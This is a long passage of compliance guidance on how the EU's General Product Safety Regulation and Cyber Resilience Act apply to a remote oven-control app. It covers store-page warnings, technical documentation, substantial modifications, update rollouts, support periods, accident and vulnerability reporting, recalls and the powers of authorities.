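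Under Article 19, an online offer, such as an app's store page, must clearly show the manufacturer's details, information identifying the product, including a picture, and any required warning. The user must therefore be able to read the warning "check that the oven is empty before pressing the button" before downloading the app. Medium-sized and large online marketplaces must give traders a way to display this information. If an app store has no suitable field, the firm can put the text in the app's description.

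Each member state decides which language its consumers can easily understand. A firm that offers its app throughout the EU may need its warnings in more than 20 languages. If it cannot afford the translations, it can limit the countries in which the store offers the app. The GPSR does not require instructions for a product that people can use safely without them. A simple meditation timer may meet that condition, but an app that controls heating remotely does not.

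The electronic address can be an email address or a contact form, but the Commission does not accept a website that offers no direct way to reach the manufacturer. Under the CRA, the contact point may not rely only on automated tools, such as a support chatbot. Giving a postal address can be awkward for people who develop apps at home, but the GPSR makes no exception for them.

### The EU responsible person

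The oven firm is established in the EU, so it is its own responsible person. For a developer in Toronto, the responsible person can be an importer, an authorised representative with a written mandate or, if there is neither, a fulfilment service provider.

The fulfilment service provider option hardly fits software. Such a provider offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and an app store could reasonably deny that it does any of them. The developer should therefore appoint an authorised representative rather than assume that the store will take on the role.

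The representative must verify that the technical documentation exists and be able to supply it to authorities. Where the risks call for it, the representative must also check regularly that the product still matches the documentation, and keep evidence of those checks. A representative who has only an old copy cannot do this for an app that changes every three weeks, so the contract should provide access to the current documentation and notice of each release that affects safety.

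### When a new version needs its own file

The Commission's guidelines call for one file per product model, not per unit. Variants need separate documentation if they differ in ways that may affect safety, such as composition, functions or colour. A colour change can affect safety in an app too, if it makes the "on" and "off" icons harder to tell apart.

If the oven firm sells a basic app that only shows the temperature and a full app that can start the oven, it needs a technical file for each. The Android and iPhone versions of an app do the same job, but their battery-saving features may interrupt commands differently. One file with a common part and a separate risk and test section for each platform should be enough, since a file may consist of several documents.

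An ordinary bug fix needs only an entry in the existing file and a repeat of the affected tests. A new function such as remote start needs a new risk analysis, and the firm must also check whether it is legally a substantial modification. If it is, the new version may need a new declaration of conformity, according to the European Commission's FAQs. Under the same FAQs, after a redesign and reassessment, the CRA file must cover all versions, describe the changes and explain how to tell the versions apart.

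The firm should save a read-only copy of the technical documentation with every release. If it keeps overwriting one document, the document will cover only the current version, and the firm will have no proof of what it knew when it released earlier ones.

### Common defects

- **The firm wrote the file after release.** Document histories usually reveal this, and a risk analysis from April cannot have influenced an app released in March.
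- A risk has no linked test and no reason for leaving it out.
- The tests are genuine, but the developers ran them on an earlier build and then changed the code that sends commands.
- **The file covers only the app.** It omits the server release and the oven's firmware, so nobody can reconstruct the system that the firm tested.
- The firm claims to follow a standard without saying which parts.
- A measure exists only on paper. For example, the file contains a warning that the designers later removed from the screen or never translated for the Polish store page.
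- The bill of materials dates from the first release, and 12 of the components have changed since then.
- The only copy is in the account of a contractor who has left, or in a format that nobody will be able to open in 2036.

A colleague who did not write the file can find many of these defects in an afternoon by tracing one warning in the app back to a risk, and another risk forward to a test result and a build number. The firm should do this before each major release, while it can still correct the product as well as the file.

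## Releasing updates and ending support

The oven app changes every few weeks, and before each release the firm has to decide how much of its safety work to repeat. The GPSR and the CRA both attach serious legal consequences to a "substantial modification" and define the term differently, so an update can be substantial under one law but not the other.

### The GPSR test

Article 13(3) of the European Union's GPSR covers changes "by physical or digital means". A change is substantial only if it meets four conditions:

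1. It affects the product's safety. A new recipe normally does not, unless opening it sets the oven's temperature.
2. The initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A note in the file such as "we may add more functions later" foresees nothing in particular.
3. It changes the nature of a hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An update that only makes a known accident less likely does not meet this condition, however much code it replaces.
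4. Consumers did not make the change themselves or have someone make it for their own use. A customer who asks a neighbour to alter the app on her own phone does not turn the neighbour into a manufacturer.

The word "initial" matters for software with many releases. Suppose the firm extends the time limit on the oven's button from two hours to three, then four, then six. Each step looks small, but together they allow a lasagne to sit in a warm kitchen all afternoon. The firm should compare each release with the last full risk analysis as well as with the previous release.

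Under Article 13(2), anyone "other than the manufacturer" who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected, or for the entire product if the modification affects its safety. Since a change is substantial only if it affects safety, the limit to the affected part seems never to apply. The legislators may have meant that responsibility for one part is enough if the rest of the product stays as safe as before, but this is not in the text.

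The GPSR sets no express consequence for a manufacturer that substantially modifies its own product. Other provisions require the oven firm to supply only safe products and to keep its technical documentation up to date. The firm can still use the four conditions to decide when to redo the whole analysis.

### The CRA test

Under Article 3(30) of the CRA, a change made after a product reaches the market is substantial if it either affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product.

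| | GPSR | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that count | All risks to health and safety that the GPSR covers | Cybersecurity risks |
| Conditions | All four | Either of two |
| New purpose without any new risk | Not substantial | Can be substantial |
| Changes by consumers for their own use | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned, but duties depend on commercial supply |
| Manufacturer's own substantial update | No express consequence | Counts as a new product, with a new conformity assessment and support period |

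Recital 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the CRA, gives examples of which updates are substantial. New languages, icons and visual improvements generally are not. A new input field can be, because attackers may enter harmful data in it. A security update that only reduces risk is not substantial, but a manufacturer cannot avoid the test by putting a new feature in the same download as a security fix.

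### What the Commission's guidance adds

On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the CRA with 67 examples. Its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* states that the guidance is non-binding. The examples in the table come from the public draft from March, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (European Commission, 2026).

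| Update | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard that only displayed data from machines can now control them | Yes | New purpose |
| A messaging app adds group chats | No | The original risk assessment covered them |
| A monitoring system switches on automatic control | No | The original assessment covered the risks and the safeguards |
| An app adds a "remember me" login | Yes | Nobody had assessed the theft of stored login data |
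| A program can export unencrypted diagnostic logs | Yes | Sensitive data may leak |
| A patch corrects a faulty input check | No | It only reduces risk |
| A security update replaces encryption on the user's device with a remote service | Yes | New purpose, despite the security aim |

SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an analysis by a security firm, confirms that the final text also bases the assessment on a change's effect, not on its version number or the amount of code. It too mentions persistent logins and diagnostic exports as small features that can matter. The draft suggests judging an update by whether it opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known one.

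The Commission puts a lot of weight on whether the manufacturer foresaw a risk. Article 3(30) does not mention foresight. Recital 39 mentions it for a change of purpose but not for an increase in risk, though recital 38 partly supports the Commission's reading. That reading makes planned features cheaper to release, but it could reward firms for guessing. A manufacturer assessing automatic start in 2027 can determine little about the risks of a learning model that its developers choose in 2029. The draft limits this problem by requiring that the manufacturer has already described and assessed the risks and put safeguards in place.

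In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked for a test that would work "without requiring extensive legal analysis for each update", and for security updates alone to be exempt by default. The Commission largely accepted the second request. On the first, SCHUTZWERK finds that the guidance still requires manufacturers to examine the facts of their own product, and SCHUTZWERK recommends a short security review before every release.

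Under the draft, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product can reuse earlier tests and documents for the unchanged parts, and an outside assessor should concentrate on what changed. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the final guidance clarifies that the manufacturer has to bring only the substantially modified part into compliance.

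### Three updates to the oven app

| Update | GPSR | CRA | Main tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Usually not substantial | Not substantial | Stolen password, recorded commands, late commands, "off" |
| Redesigned start button | Substantial if it increases the risk of an unintended start | Probably not substantial | Pocket touches, screen test with users |
| Automatic start | Substantial unless the firm had assessed it | Substantial unless the firm had assessed it | Nearly all, plus new tests of the learning function |

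**The security patch** replaces a library that checks whether commands are genuine. It removes a flaw and does not change the app's purpose, so it is not a substantial modification under the CRA. If the firm found the flaw itself, Article 13(6) requires the firm to tell whoever maintains the library and to share any fix it has written.

A security patch can still make the oven less safe. For example, the new library might reject every command from a phone whose clock is a minute wrong. If the owner then tapped "off", the oven would keep heating until the end of the set cooking time. If nobody foresaw this, the patch meets all four GPSR conditions. The solution is to apply the strict check to "on" commands and a more tolerant one to "off" commands, since an attacker who turns an oven off does much less harm than one who turns it on.

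The redesign replaces the slide control with a large round button because users found sliding awkward. The firm had added the slide control to stop a phone in a pocket from starting the oven, and the new button removes that protection because it needs only a single tap. The oven's own button limits the danger to the two hours after someone has prepared the oven, but a toddler could put a plastic toy inside during that time. A firm that reviews its releases only for cybersecurity would miss this risk, because under the CRA the redesign looks like a visual improvement.

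With automatic start, the app learns when to preheat the oven, which the user used to decide. This resembles the Commission's dashboard example, so it is probably a new purpose under the CRA. Automatic start also creates a new hazard under the GPSR. If the oven still requires a recent button press, the app can choose when cooking starts but cannot heat an oven that nobody has prepared.

### A release procedure

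A developer describes what changed, including third-party components, server code and settings. Someone else then goes through the hazard list and asks whether the change could cause any of the hazards, weaken a safeguard or mislead a user. For security, SCHUTZWERK's checklist covers changes to interfaces, data flows, access rights, the environment in which the software runs, and outside components. The firm releasing the update records its answers under both legal tests, even if both answers are "not substantial".

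The links between hazards and tests show which tests to repeat after a change. Developers sometimes misjudge what a change affects, so the firm should also run a short, fixed set of tests before every release, covering unprepared ovens, late commands and lost "off" commands. During a rollout, old and new versions of the app use the same server, so the testers need to try both.

The firm might release the update in stages, starting with 1% of households, then moving to 10%, 50% and everyone. The first households are ordinary customers, so the assessment has to be complete before they receive the update. The CRA's preamble allows manufacturers to release unfinished software for a limited time for testing, but they should not force users to install it.

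The firm should monitor the rollout and set rules in advance for when to stop it. It should stop if an oven starts even once without explanation. For more common problems, it needs a threshold. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 commands is normally an "off" command that the oven never confirms, or about five in 10,000. If the update hasn't changed that rate, the firm will see 12 or more cases in 10,000 commands in only about one rollout in 200. If the update has tripled the rate, the firm will see 12 or more about four times in five, so 12 is a reasonable stopping point.

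If each household sends 1,000 commands over eight years, 10,000 households send 10,000 commands in about three days. The 1% stage would need a month to send as many. A clean first stage is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. The main benefit of the first stage is that a bad fault reaches fewer kitchens.

**Firms need a way to reverse a faulty update.** An app store may not let a developer push an older version to phones that already have the new one, so the firm may have to republish the old code under a new version number. Doing so can also reopen a security hole that the update closed. A server-side switch that turns off only the new function is faster and safer, provided the firm has tested it in advance.

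For each update, the file needs the new build numbers, the impact analysis, the test results, the new bill of materials, the dates of each stage and the name of the person who approved the release. Under the CRA, the risk assessment and documentation must stay current whether or not the update is substantial.

### Patching quickly or testing first

Annex I of the CRA requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay". It also calls for automatic security updates where they suit the product, with a way for users to postpone them or opt out. A faulty patch could therefore reach most households within days, and could install while an appliance such as an oven is in use.

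Suppose attackers are starting five ovens a day through the firm's server, and the ovens have no button check. An untested patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that starts all 100,000 ovens. Two days of testing would catch nine in ten such faults, and any remaining fault becomes apparent as soon as the first households install the patch. The figures are invented.

| Choice | Starts by attackers during the delay | Average starts from a faulty patch |
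|---|---|---|
| Release untested to everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Test for two days, then release to everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Release untested to 1% for a day, then to everyone | About 5 | 1 |
| Turn off remote start, test for two days, then release in stages | 0 | 0.1 |

The result depends on the figures. If the chance of such a fault were 1 in 100,000, an immediate release to everyone would cause one unwanted start on average, compared with the ten that attackers would cause during a two-day wait. The last option is best in both cases, because turning off remote start protects people while the developers work. However, turning it off only helps if the attack passes through the server, and customers lose the function for a few days.

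Annex I also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This makes the conflict easier to manage, since a patch that changes 20 lines needs a much shorter impact analysis than one that also adds a new function such as automatic start.

### How long support lasts

Article 13 of the CRA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, requires manufacturers to set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. They must consider users' reasonable expectations, the nature and purpose of the product, and any EU law on the product's lifetime. They may also consider the support periods of similar products and of important third-party components. The support period must be at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time.

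The support period therefore depends on how long people are expected to use the product, rather than defaulting to five years. The oven app needs about eight years of support because owners keep their ovens that long. An app for a music festival that lasts one summer could have a support period of a few months.

Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. If the oven firm issues its last patch in January 2036 and ends support in March, it must still offer that patch until January 2046.

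During this time, a manufacturer may fix vulnerabilities in the latest version only, provided users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without additional costs for their hardware or software environment. Under the Commission's draft, having to buy new hardware is an additional cost, but ordinary effort, such as testing or changing settings, is not. If version 6 of the app needs an oven with a camera, the firm must keep patching version 5 for households whose ovens lack one until version 5's support period ends.

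Manufacturers should notify users when support ends, where technically feasible, in addition to showing the end month and year at purchase. Under the draft, manufacturers should also tell users who have not upgraded that their version will get no more fixes. SCHUTZWERK recommends a register that lists, for each version, the end of support, what the manufacturer told buyers, how users can upgrade and who is responsible for it.

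### When is a new version placed on the market?

Developers have worried that the support period could restart with every sale. In August 2026, Michael Tsai's blog quoted Ron Elemans, who wrote that the five-year period resets whenever someone buys a particular version of an app.

The Commission's draft instead dates every copy of a version from when the manufacturer first offered it, as if "a virtually infinite number of copies" had been placed on the market at once. A minor update keeps that date, but a substantial modification gets a new one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that minor updates and bug fixes also do not automatically start a new five-year period under the final guidance.

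This approach is practical for developers but gives late buyers less support. If a version has five years of support and someone buys it in the last month, they get one month of fixes. The approach also fits awkwardly with recital 38 of the CRA, under which each individual product should have all available security patches when it reaches the market. Under the Commission's interpretation, a copy can count as having reached the market years before anyone downloads it.

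The date also determines whether the CRA's main duties apply. In the example file, version 4.2 of the oven app came out on 8 March 2027. If a household downloads it on 20 December 2027, that copy still predates the main duties under the draft, even though they begin on 11 December. The duties would apply only if the app were substantially modified on or after 11 December, for example by adding automatic start. The firm would have to be able to show an authority that its other updates were not substantial modifications. If a court counted each download separately, the main duties would apply to the December copy immediately.

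The draft limits this reading to standalone software supplied digitally. It also states that the guidance does not apply to other EU laws, so the Commission's unit-by-unit approach under the GPSR is unchanged.

It is unclear whether an update sent to an existing user is a new unit under the GPSR or a change to a product the user already has. If it is a new unit, the manufacturer needs a complete risk analysis for every release. If it is a change, the GPSR barely covers it, because Article 13(2) deals only with changes made by someone other than the manufacturer. The manufacturer should assume it needs the analysis, since new customers will download the same version anyway.

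### Old versions that people still use

The GPSR sets no support period and does not expressly require manufacturers to issue updates. But its definition of a safe product refers to "the actual duration of use", and people may use an app for longer than its developer intended. Article 9(8) sets no end date for a manufacturer's duty to act immediately if it has reason to believe that a product it placed on the market is dangerous.

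Article 6 requires manufacturers to consider the effect of other products that people will foreseeably use with theirs, and phone updates are easy to foresee. A manufacturer could object that the general safety requirement applies when it supplies a product, and that it cannot be responsible indefinitely for changes in other companies' phones. This objection has some merit if an app was safe when supplied and a new operating system breaks it ten years later. The text does not settle how far the Article 6 duty extends for software the manufacturer no longer supports.

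Suppose that in 2037, a year after support ended, 2,000 households still use version 5. A phone update stops the app from warning them that the oven is on, and the firm receives several complaints. Although CRA support has ended, the firm must still investigate the complaints and act if the app has become dangerous. But it may not need to patch ten-year-old code. If it can block remote start for version 5 on the server and keep "off" working, it may remove most of the danger in an afternoon.

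The firm should plan for this before the first release, because the server will eventually close too. It can announce the date a year ahead, stop new downloads, and then disable remote start. It should remove remote "off" and the temperature display last. The oven must still work safely from its own controls after the server shuts down, and the testers can check this now by unplugging the router.

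## Responding to complaints, accidents and dangerous defects

Under Article 9 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), a manufacturer must give consumers a public way to report accidents and safety problems, such as a phone number, an electronic address or a section of its website. It must take account of people with disabilities when doing so. It must also investigate the complaints and accident reports that concern safety. These duties are the same for a complaint made years after release as for one made in the first week.

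### From complaint to corrective measure

A customer is more likely to leave a two-star review saying "oven was on when I got home" than to call the product "dangerous". The duty to act depends on the information the manufacturer has, so a review that support staff have read can count even if the customer never used the official channel. The manufacturer should search reviews and support messages every day for terms such as "smoke" and "by itself".

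The investigator asks when the incident happened and which app version was in use, and saves the server logs before the system overwrites them. Some complaints have harmless explanations. For example, a teenager may have started the oven from her own phone, and the logs will show which phone sent the command.

The firm must keep an internal register of complaints, recalls and corrective measures. It may store personal data there only while it needs them for the investigation, and for no more than five years. Yet Article 15 requires it to be able, for ten years, to describe complaints and known accidents to an authority. It can meet both requirements by keeping an anonymous description of each event and storing customers' names in a separate file that it deletes early.

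A manufacturer must act as soon as it has "reason to believe" that its product is dangerous, so it can't wait for proof. It has to do three things immediately:

- correct the product, or withdraw or recall it
- inform consumers
- inform the authorities of every member state where the product is available, through the Safety Business Gateway

The notices describe the risk, the measures taken and, if available, the number of products still in circulation in each country. For an app, the nearest equivalent is the number of installations that have recently contacted the server. The firm must also tell other businesses in the supply chain, in this case the oven's maker and the app stores.

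### Which accidents must be reported

Article 20 of the GPSR adds a separate duty to report accidents. Manufacturers must report any event associated with the use of a product that led to a person's death or to serious adverse effects on their health and safety, whether permanent or temporary. These effects include injuries, illnesses and chronic conditions. The manufacturer must notify the authorities of the country where the accident happened "without undue delay" after learning of it, but the GPSR does not set a deadline in hours.

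| Event | Accident report? | Duty to correct the product? |
|---|---|---|
| The oven starts by itself and a child goes to hospital with burns | Yes | Yes |
| The oven starts by itself and the kitchen burns down, but nobody is hurt | No | Almost certainly |
| The oven starts by itself and the owner turns it off | No | Yes, if the fault makes the app dangerous |
| A user touches the hot door and needs only cold water | Probably not | Yes, if the app showed "off" |
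| A companion chatbot encourages self-harm and the user is badly injured | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Yes |

As the second row shows, a firm cannot rely on accident reports alone to detect dangerous defects. A fire in an empty flat falls below the reporting threshold, even though another such fire could kill someone.

Two points in Article 20 are unclear. It does not define "serious", so a firm has to decide whether, for example, a burn that heals in three weeks qualifies. It also refers to accidents "caused by" a product in one paragraph and to events "associated with" its use in the next. A firm that waits to establish the cause may report weeks late. It is safer to report a serious injury that the product may plausibly have caused and say that the investigation is continuing.

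The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) confirm that the accident duty also covers products under harmonisation law, so the oven's maker has to report too. Companies cannot use the gateway to report a competitor's product.

Each authority sees only the notifications sent to its own country. A firm can attach its risk assessment, but the authority may grade the risk differently. If the authority or the firm takes a corrective measure against a serious risk, the authority has four working days to notify Safety Gate. The Commission then has up to four more working days to check the notification before passing it on to the other member states. The two steps together can take more than a week, which is another reason for the firm to inform every country itself.

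### The CRA's separate clock

The European Union's CRA requires manufacturers to report two kinds of security event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, which is a weakness for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that the manufacturer's own tester finds does not count as one, however dangerous it is.

A severe incident is one that impairs, or could impair, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could let malicious code run in the product or on a user's systems. The early warning must state whether the firm suspects a malicious act, which implies that incidents need not be malicious. A server crash that stops thousands of households from turning off their ovens might therefore qualify.

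| | GPSR accident | CRA exploited vulnerability | CRA severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Without undue delay | Early warning within 24 hours | Early warning within 24 hours |
| Full notification | More details if the authority asks | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |
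| Recipient | Authority where the accident happened | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | National cybersecurity team and ENISA |
| Tool | Safety Business Gateway | Single Reporting Platform | Single Reporting Platform |

ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national teams, called CSIRTs, help to deal with security incidents.

Both the 24-hour deadline for the early warning and the 72-hour deadline for the notification run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so a firm that takes a full day to send the warning has two days left for the notification. Because weekends count, a firm with eight employees needs at least two people who can log in and send a report on a Sunday. The early warning can be very short. For an exploited vulnerability, the CRA specifies only a list of the member states where the firm knows its product is available.

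The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may inform users instead. The CSIRT gives market surveillance authorities the information they need, but this does not replace a report through the Safety Business Gateway. Under Article 17, notifying does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability, but the article does not protect the manufacturer from liability for the defect.

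According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the Commission's July guidance confirms that the reporting duty continues after support ends. If attackers exploit version 5 of the oven app in 2037, the firm has to report it within 24 hours of finding out, even though the CRA no longer requires it to fix security flaws in that version. The firm does not have to search its old products for such attacks.

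Critics of the reporting rule have argued that it makes users less safe, because manufacturers must describe flaws to government bodies before a patch exists. The details could then leak to attackers, or a government could exploit the flaw itself. The CRA reduces this danger by requiring few technical details at first and allowing a CSIRT to delay sharing a notification in exceptional circumstances. Supporters of early reporting can reply that, by definition, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. Their argument is stronger when an attack is spreading quickly than when one attacker has hit a few targets and a patch is two days away, where the critics have the better case.

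### The first three months of reporting

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began, as Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Manufacturers had little time to prepare. ENISA named the national teams that would receive reports only a week before the launch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026). According to the same independent guide, it published the platform's address and user manual on 10 September.

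Markovic writes that companies have to fill in a web form for each event, because the first version of the platform cannot yet receive reports from their own systems. The platform was available only in English at launch, whereas the Safety Business Gateway works in every official EU language. A company's representative signs in with an EU Login account and can file up to 20 notifications before the national team has to verify the representative's link to the company.

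The manufacturer has to notify the right national team, normally the one in the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it notifies the wrong one, that team may invalidate the notification, and the manufacturer then has to resubmit it, possibly after the deadline. A developer in Toronto with no establishment in the EU notifies the team in its authorised representative's country. If it has no representative, it uses the first of these that applies: its importer's country, its distributor's country, or the country with the most users.

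The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of near misses or of flaws that nobody has exploited. Addleshaw Goddard recommends considering a voluntary report if it is unclear how to classify an event, but for now a manufacturer would have to contact its national team or ENISA another way. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre has an emergency email address for mandatory reports, but it accepts emails only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. The manufacturer must still file through the platform once it is back.

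ENISA does not appear to have published the number of reports so far. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028, so it is too early to say whether the duty is helping authorities stop attacks.

### What withdrawal, recall and refund mean for an app

Under the GPSR, withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching consumers, and recall aims to get a product back from people who already have it. A software firm has to work out what each of these means for software.

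| Measure | What the firm does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Removes the app from the stores | Everyone who has installed it still has it |
| Remote disabling | Makes the server refuse "on" commands | Commands that reach the oven directly by Bluetooth |
| Forced update | Blocks the old version until the user installs the new one | Phones that cannot run the new version |
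| Recall | Tells users to stop using the app and offers a remedy | People who miss or ignore the notice |

Remote disabling is fast, but as with an unsupported version, it should leave remote "off" working.

It is unclear whether a software patch can count as a recall. A firm can argue that it does not, because nobody returns the product. The patch would then be an ordinary corrective measure, and the firm would have to give users a safety warning if they needed one, but would not have to offer the choice of remedies that comes with a recall. However, Article 37 lists free software updates among the things a business may have to supply when consumers repair a recalled product themselves, so the legislators expected that an update could be the repair in a recall.

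A firm should treat a software fix as a recall if users have to stop using a function until they install the fix, or if they lose the function permanently. A patch that makes a product safer by reducing its performance leaves customers with less than they paid for. In January 2025, Google sent its Pixel 4a phones an automatic update that reduced battery capacity on some of them, and offered the affected owners a new battery, a payment or credit towards another phone. Australia's product-safety regulator listed the update as a recall because the batteries could overheat.

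A written recall notice must have the headline "Product safety recall", identify the product, describe the hazard and tell consumers to stop using the product immediately. Companies may not use words that make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or say that nobody has reported an accident.

A firm must use the customer data it holds to directly contact everyone affected. App developers can show a notice on the app's first screen, but they should also send an email, because some people have turned off notifications or no longer open the app. If the firm cannot reach everyone, it must publish the notice widely, for example on its website and social media.

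A business must normally let consumers choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or a refund of at least the price they paid. It may offer only one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. For a free app, the minimum refund is zero, so repair is usually the only remedy worth having. For a €40 game, the studio could offer a patch or a €40 refund. The minimum refund for a subscription is harder to determine because the GPSR does not specify how many months' payments count as the price.

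Consumers may also have contractual rights against the seller. According to the European Commission's GPSR guidelines, recall remedies have no time limit, and consumers do not have to prove that the product is dangerous. A consumer who has received a remedy under one set of rules cannot claim another for the same safety problem under the other.

### When is a patch enough?

In early 2019, Iceland notified Safety Gate of the ENOX Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch with GPS. Its app exchanged unencrypted data with a server that did not authenticate requests. A stranger could locate or contact the child, or make the watch call another number. The alert listed a recall from consumers. ENOX objected, saying the watch had passed tests in Germany.

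On 12 September 2023, ANFR, the French radio-frequency agency, announced that it had ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 in France. In a test that simulated a phone held in the hand or carried in a trouser pocket, the body absorbed 5.74 watts per kilogram, above the limit of 4. The agency also told Apple to correct the phones it had already sold, or else recall them. Apple disputed the finding but prepared an update for France that stopped the phone from raising its transmission power when it sensed that it was not near a body. The agency tested an updated phone and found it below the limit.

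A patch suited the iPhone because software controlled the excess, the manufacturer could send an update to the phones, and a laboratory could repeat the test that the phone had failed. The watch's security, however, depended on its app and a server, and no single measurement could show that strangers were locked out. Both cases concerned devices, so they do not settle how an authority would treat a dangerous app that a company supplies without a device.

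A patch is therefore enough if it removes the cause, reaches the people at risk and leaves the product working as promised. Until it reaches them, something else has to protect them. If the fault has damaged hardware, such as the oven's thermostat, the firm or the oven's maker also has to repair or replace the part.

The Commission's guidelines tell manufacturers to monitor how effective their corrective measures are, and to adapt them if necessary, but they do not give a measure of success. A simple one combines the share of households that have installed the patch, *c*, with the share of dangerous events that the patch prevents, *e*. If households that don't update face the same risk as the others, the share of the original risk that remains is:

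1 − *c* × *e*

If 90% of households install a patch that prevents 99% of unwanted starts, about 11% of the risk remains. A perfect patch would reduce this to 10%, whereas getting 99% of households to install the existing patch would reduce it to 2%. Once a patch works reasonably well, the firm gains more by reaching the remaining households than by improving the code. The total should include phones that have been offline since the release, because they may reconnect with the old version.

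The firm also has to check that the events have stopped, which takes longer than many managers expect. Suppose a coding error caused three unexplained starts in 90 days, an average of one every 30 days. Even if the patch did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of no starts in the next 30 days. By the rule of three, the firm should wait about three times the average interval, here 90 days, before treating the absence of starts as good evidence that the patch worked. After an attack, a lack of further incidents is weaker evidence, so an outside tester should repeat the attack and try variations.

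Authorities can ask for regular progress reports and decide when the measure is complete. A report that includes the number of active installations on each version in each country, any new events and the result of the repeated test is more useful than one that includes only the release of a patch.

### One flaw under both laws

Suppose the oven firm is based in Ireland and offers its app in 12 EU countries. The oven has the safety button, and its owner is supposed to confirm every new phone at the oven. In June 2027, a flaw in the server lets an attacker skip this confirmation. The CRA's main duties do not yet apply, so the GPSR's duty to correct dangerous products covers the flaw.

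| Time | Event or action | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 11 June, 09:10 | A customer in Spain writes that the oven heated by itself and her son is in hospital with burns | GPSR: investigate and register |
| 09:40 | The firm disables remote start on the server but keeps "off" | GPSR: corrective measure |
| 11:00 | It reports the accident to the Spanish authority | GPSR, Article 20 |
| 14:00 | The logs show that a stranger paired a phone with this oven and 38 others, and started them | CRA: the 24 and 72 hours begin |
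| 17:00 | It warns all users, the authorities in all 12 countries, the oven's maker and the app stores | GPSR, Articles 9 and 35; CRA, Article 14(8) |
| Saturday 12 June, before 14:00 | It sends the early warning to the Irish CSIRT and ENISA | CRA |
| Monday 14 June, before 14:00 | It sends the full notification | CRA |
| Wednesday 16 June | It starts releasing a patch, after the checks that every update needs | GPSR; CRA |
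| Friday 25 June | It sends the final report | CRA |
| Until the authorities are satisfied | It reports on installations, new events and repeated tests | GPSR, Article 15 |

The button limited the attack to ovens that someone had prepared within the previous two hours. It probably prevented a fire, but it couldn't stop a child from touching a door that nobody expected to be hot.

At 11:00 the firm does not know whether the app caused the accident. It still reports the accident because the injury is serious and the customer's account is plausible. If the logs had shown that the boy's sister started the oven, the firm could have corrected the report that afternoon.

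The CRA's clock arguably starts at 14:00 rather than at 09:10, when the firm has a complaint but no evidence of an attacker. An authority might still argue that the firm could have checked the logs sooner. The firm can avoid the argument by sending the early warning before 09:10 on Saturday.

The deadline for the final report also depends on which measure starts the 14-day period. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) counts from a "corrective measure (e.g. patch)", which would give the firm until 30 June. But the CRA also mentions mitigating measures, and disabling remote start was one. Counting from Friday 11 June gives a deadline of 25 June. The firm should use the earlier date and send any later findings as an update.

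The attack may also qualify as a severe incident because it affected an important function. If so, the final incident report would be due by 14 July. The CRA does not specify whether one notification can cover both kinds of event. The firm can ask its CSIRT, which must offer a helpdesk for manufacturers, especially small ones. The firm should send the early warning without waiting for an answer, even though the CRA exempts small companies from fines for missing that deadline.

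The firm can restore remote start in stages, but only for patched versions, and only after the outside tester has tried and failed to pair a phone without confirming it at the oven. Households that never update will still be able to turn the oven off remotely and see its temperature.

If the same attack happened in 2028, the duty to correct the security flaw would come from Article 13(21) of the CRA instead of Article 9 of the GPSR. The GPSR would still govern the accident report to Spain and, if the firm had to recall the app, the recall notice and remedies.

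## How authorities and courts judge the evidence

After an accident such as the burn in Spain, a market surveillance authority asks whether the app is dangerous and what the firm must change, while a court asks whether the firm owes the family compensation. Both may read the same file, but they apply different laws and rules of proof.

### What an authority can demand, test and order

The authorities' powers come mainly from Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, which Article 23 of the GPSR extends to products the GPSR covers.

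| Power | Possible use with the oven app |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and technical data, including access to embedded software | Ask for the risk analysis, test results and server logs |
| Demand information about distribution and similar models | Ask how many households use each version, and which other apps share the code |
| Inspect business premises without notice | Visit the office and secure the release records |
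| Obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them | Install the app as an ordinary customer and study the commands it sends |
| Order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall | Make the firm disable remote start |
| Order an online marketplace to remove an offer | Have the store page taken down within two working days |

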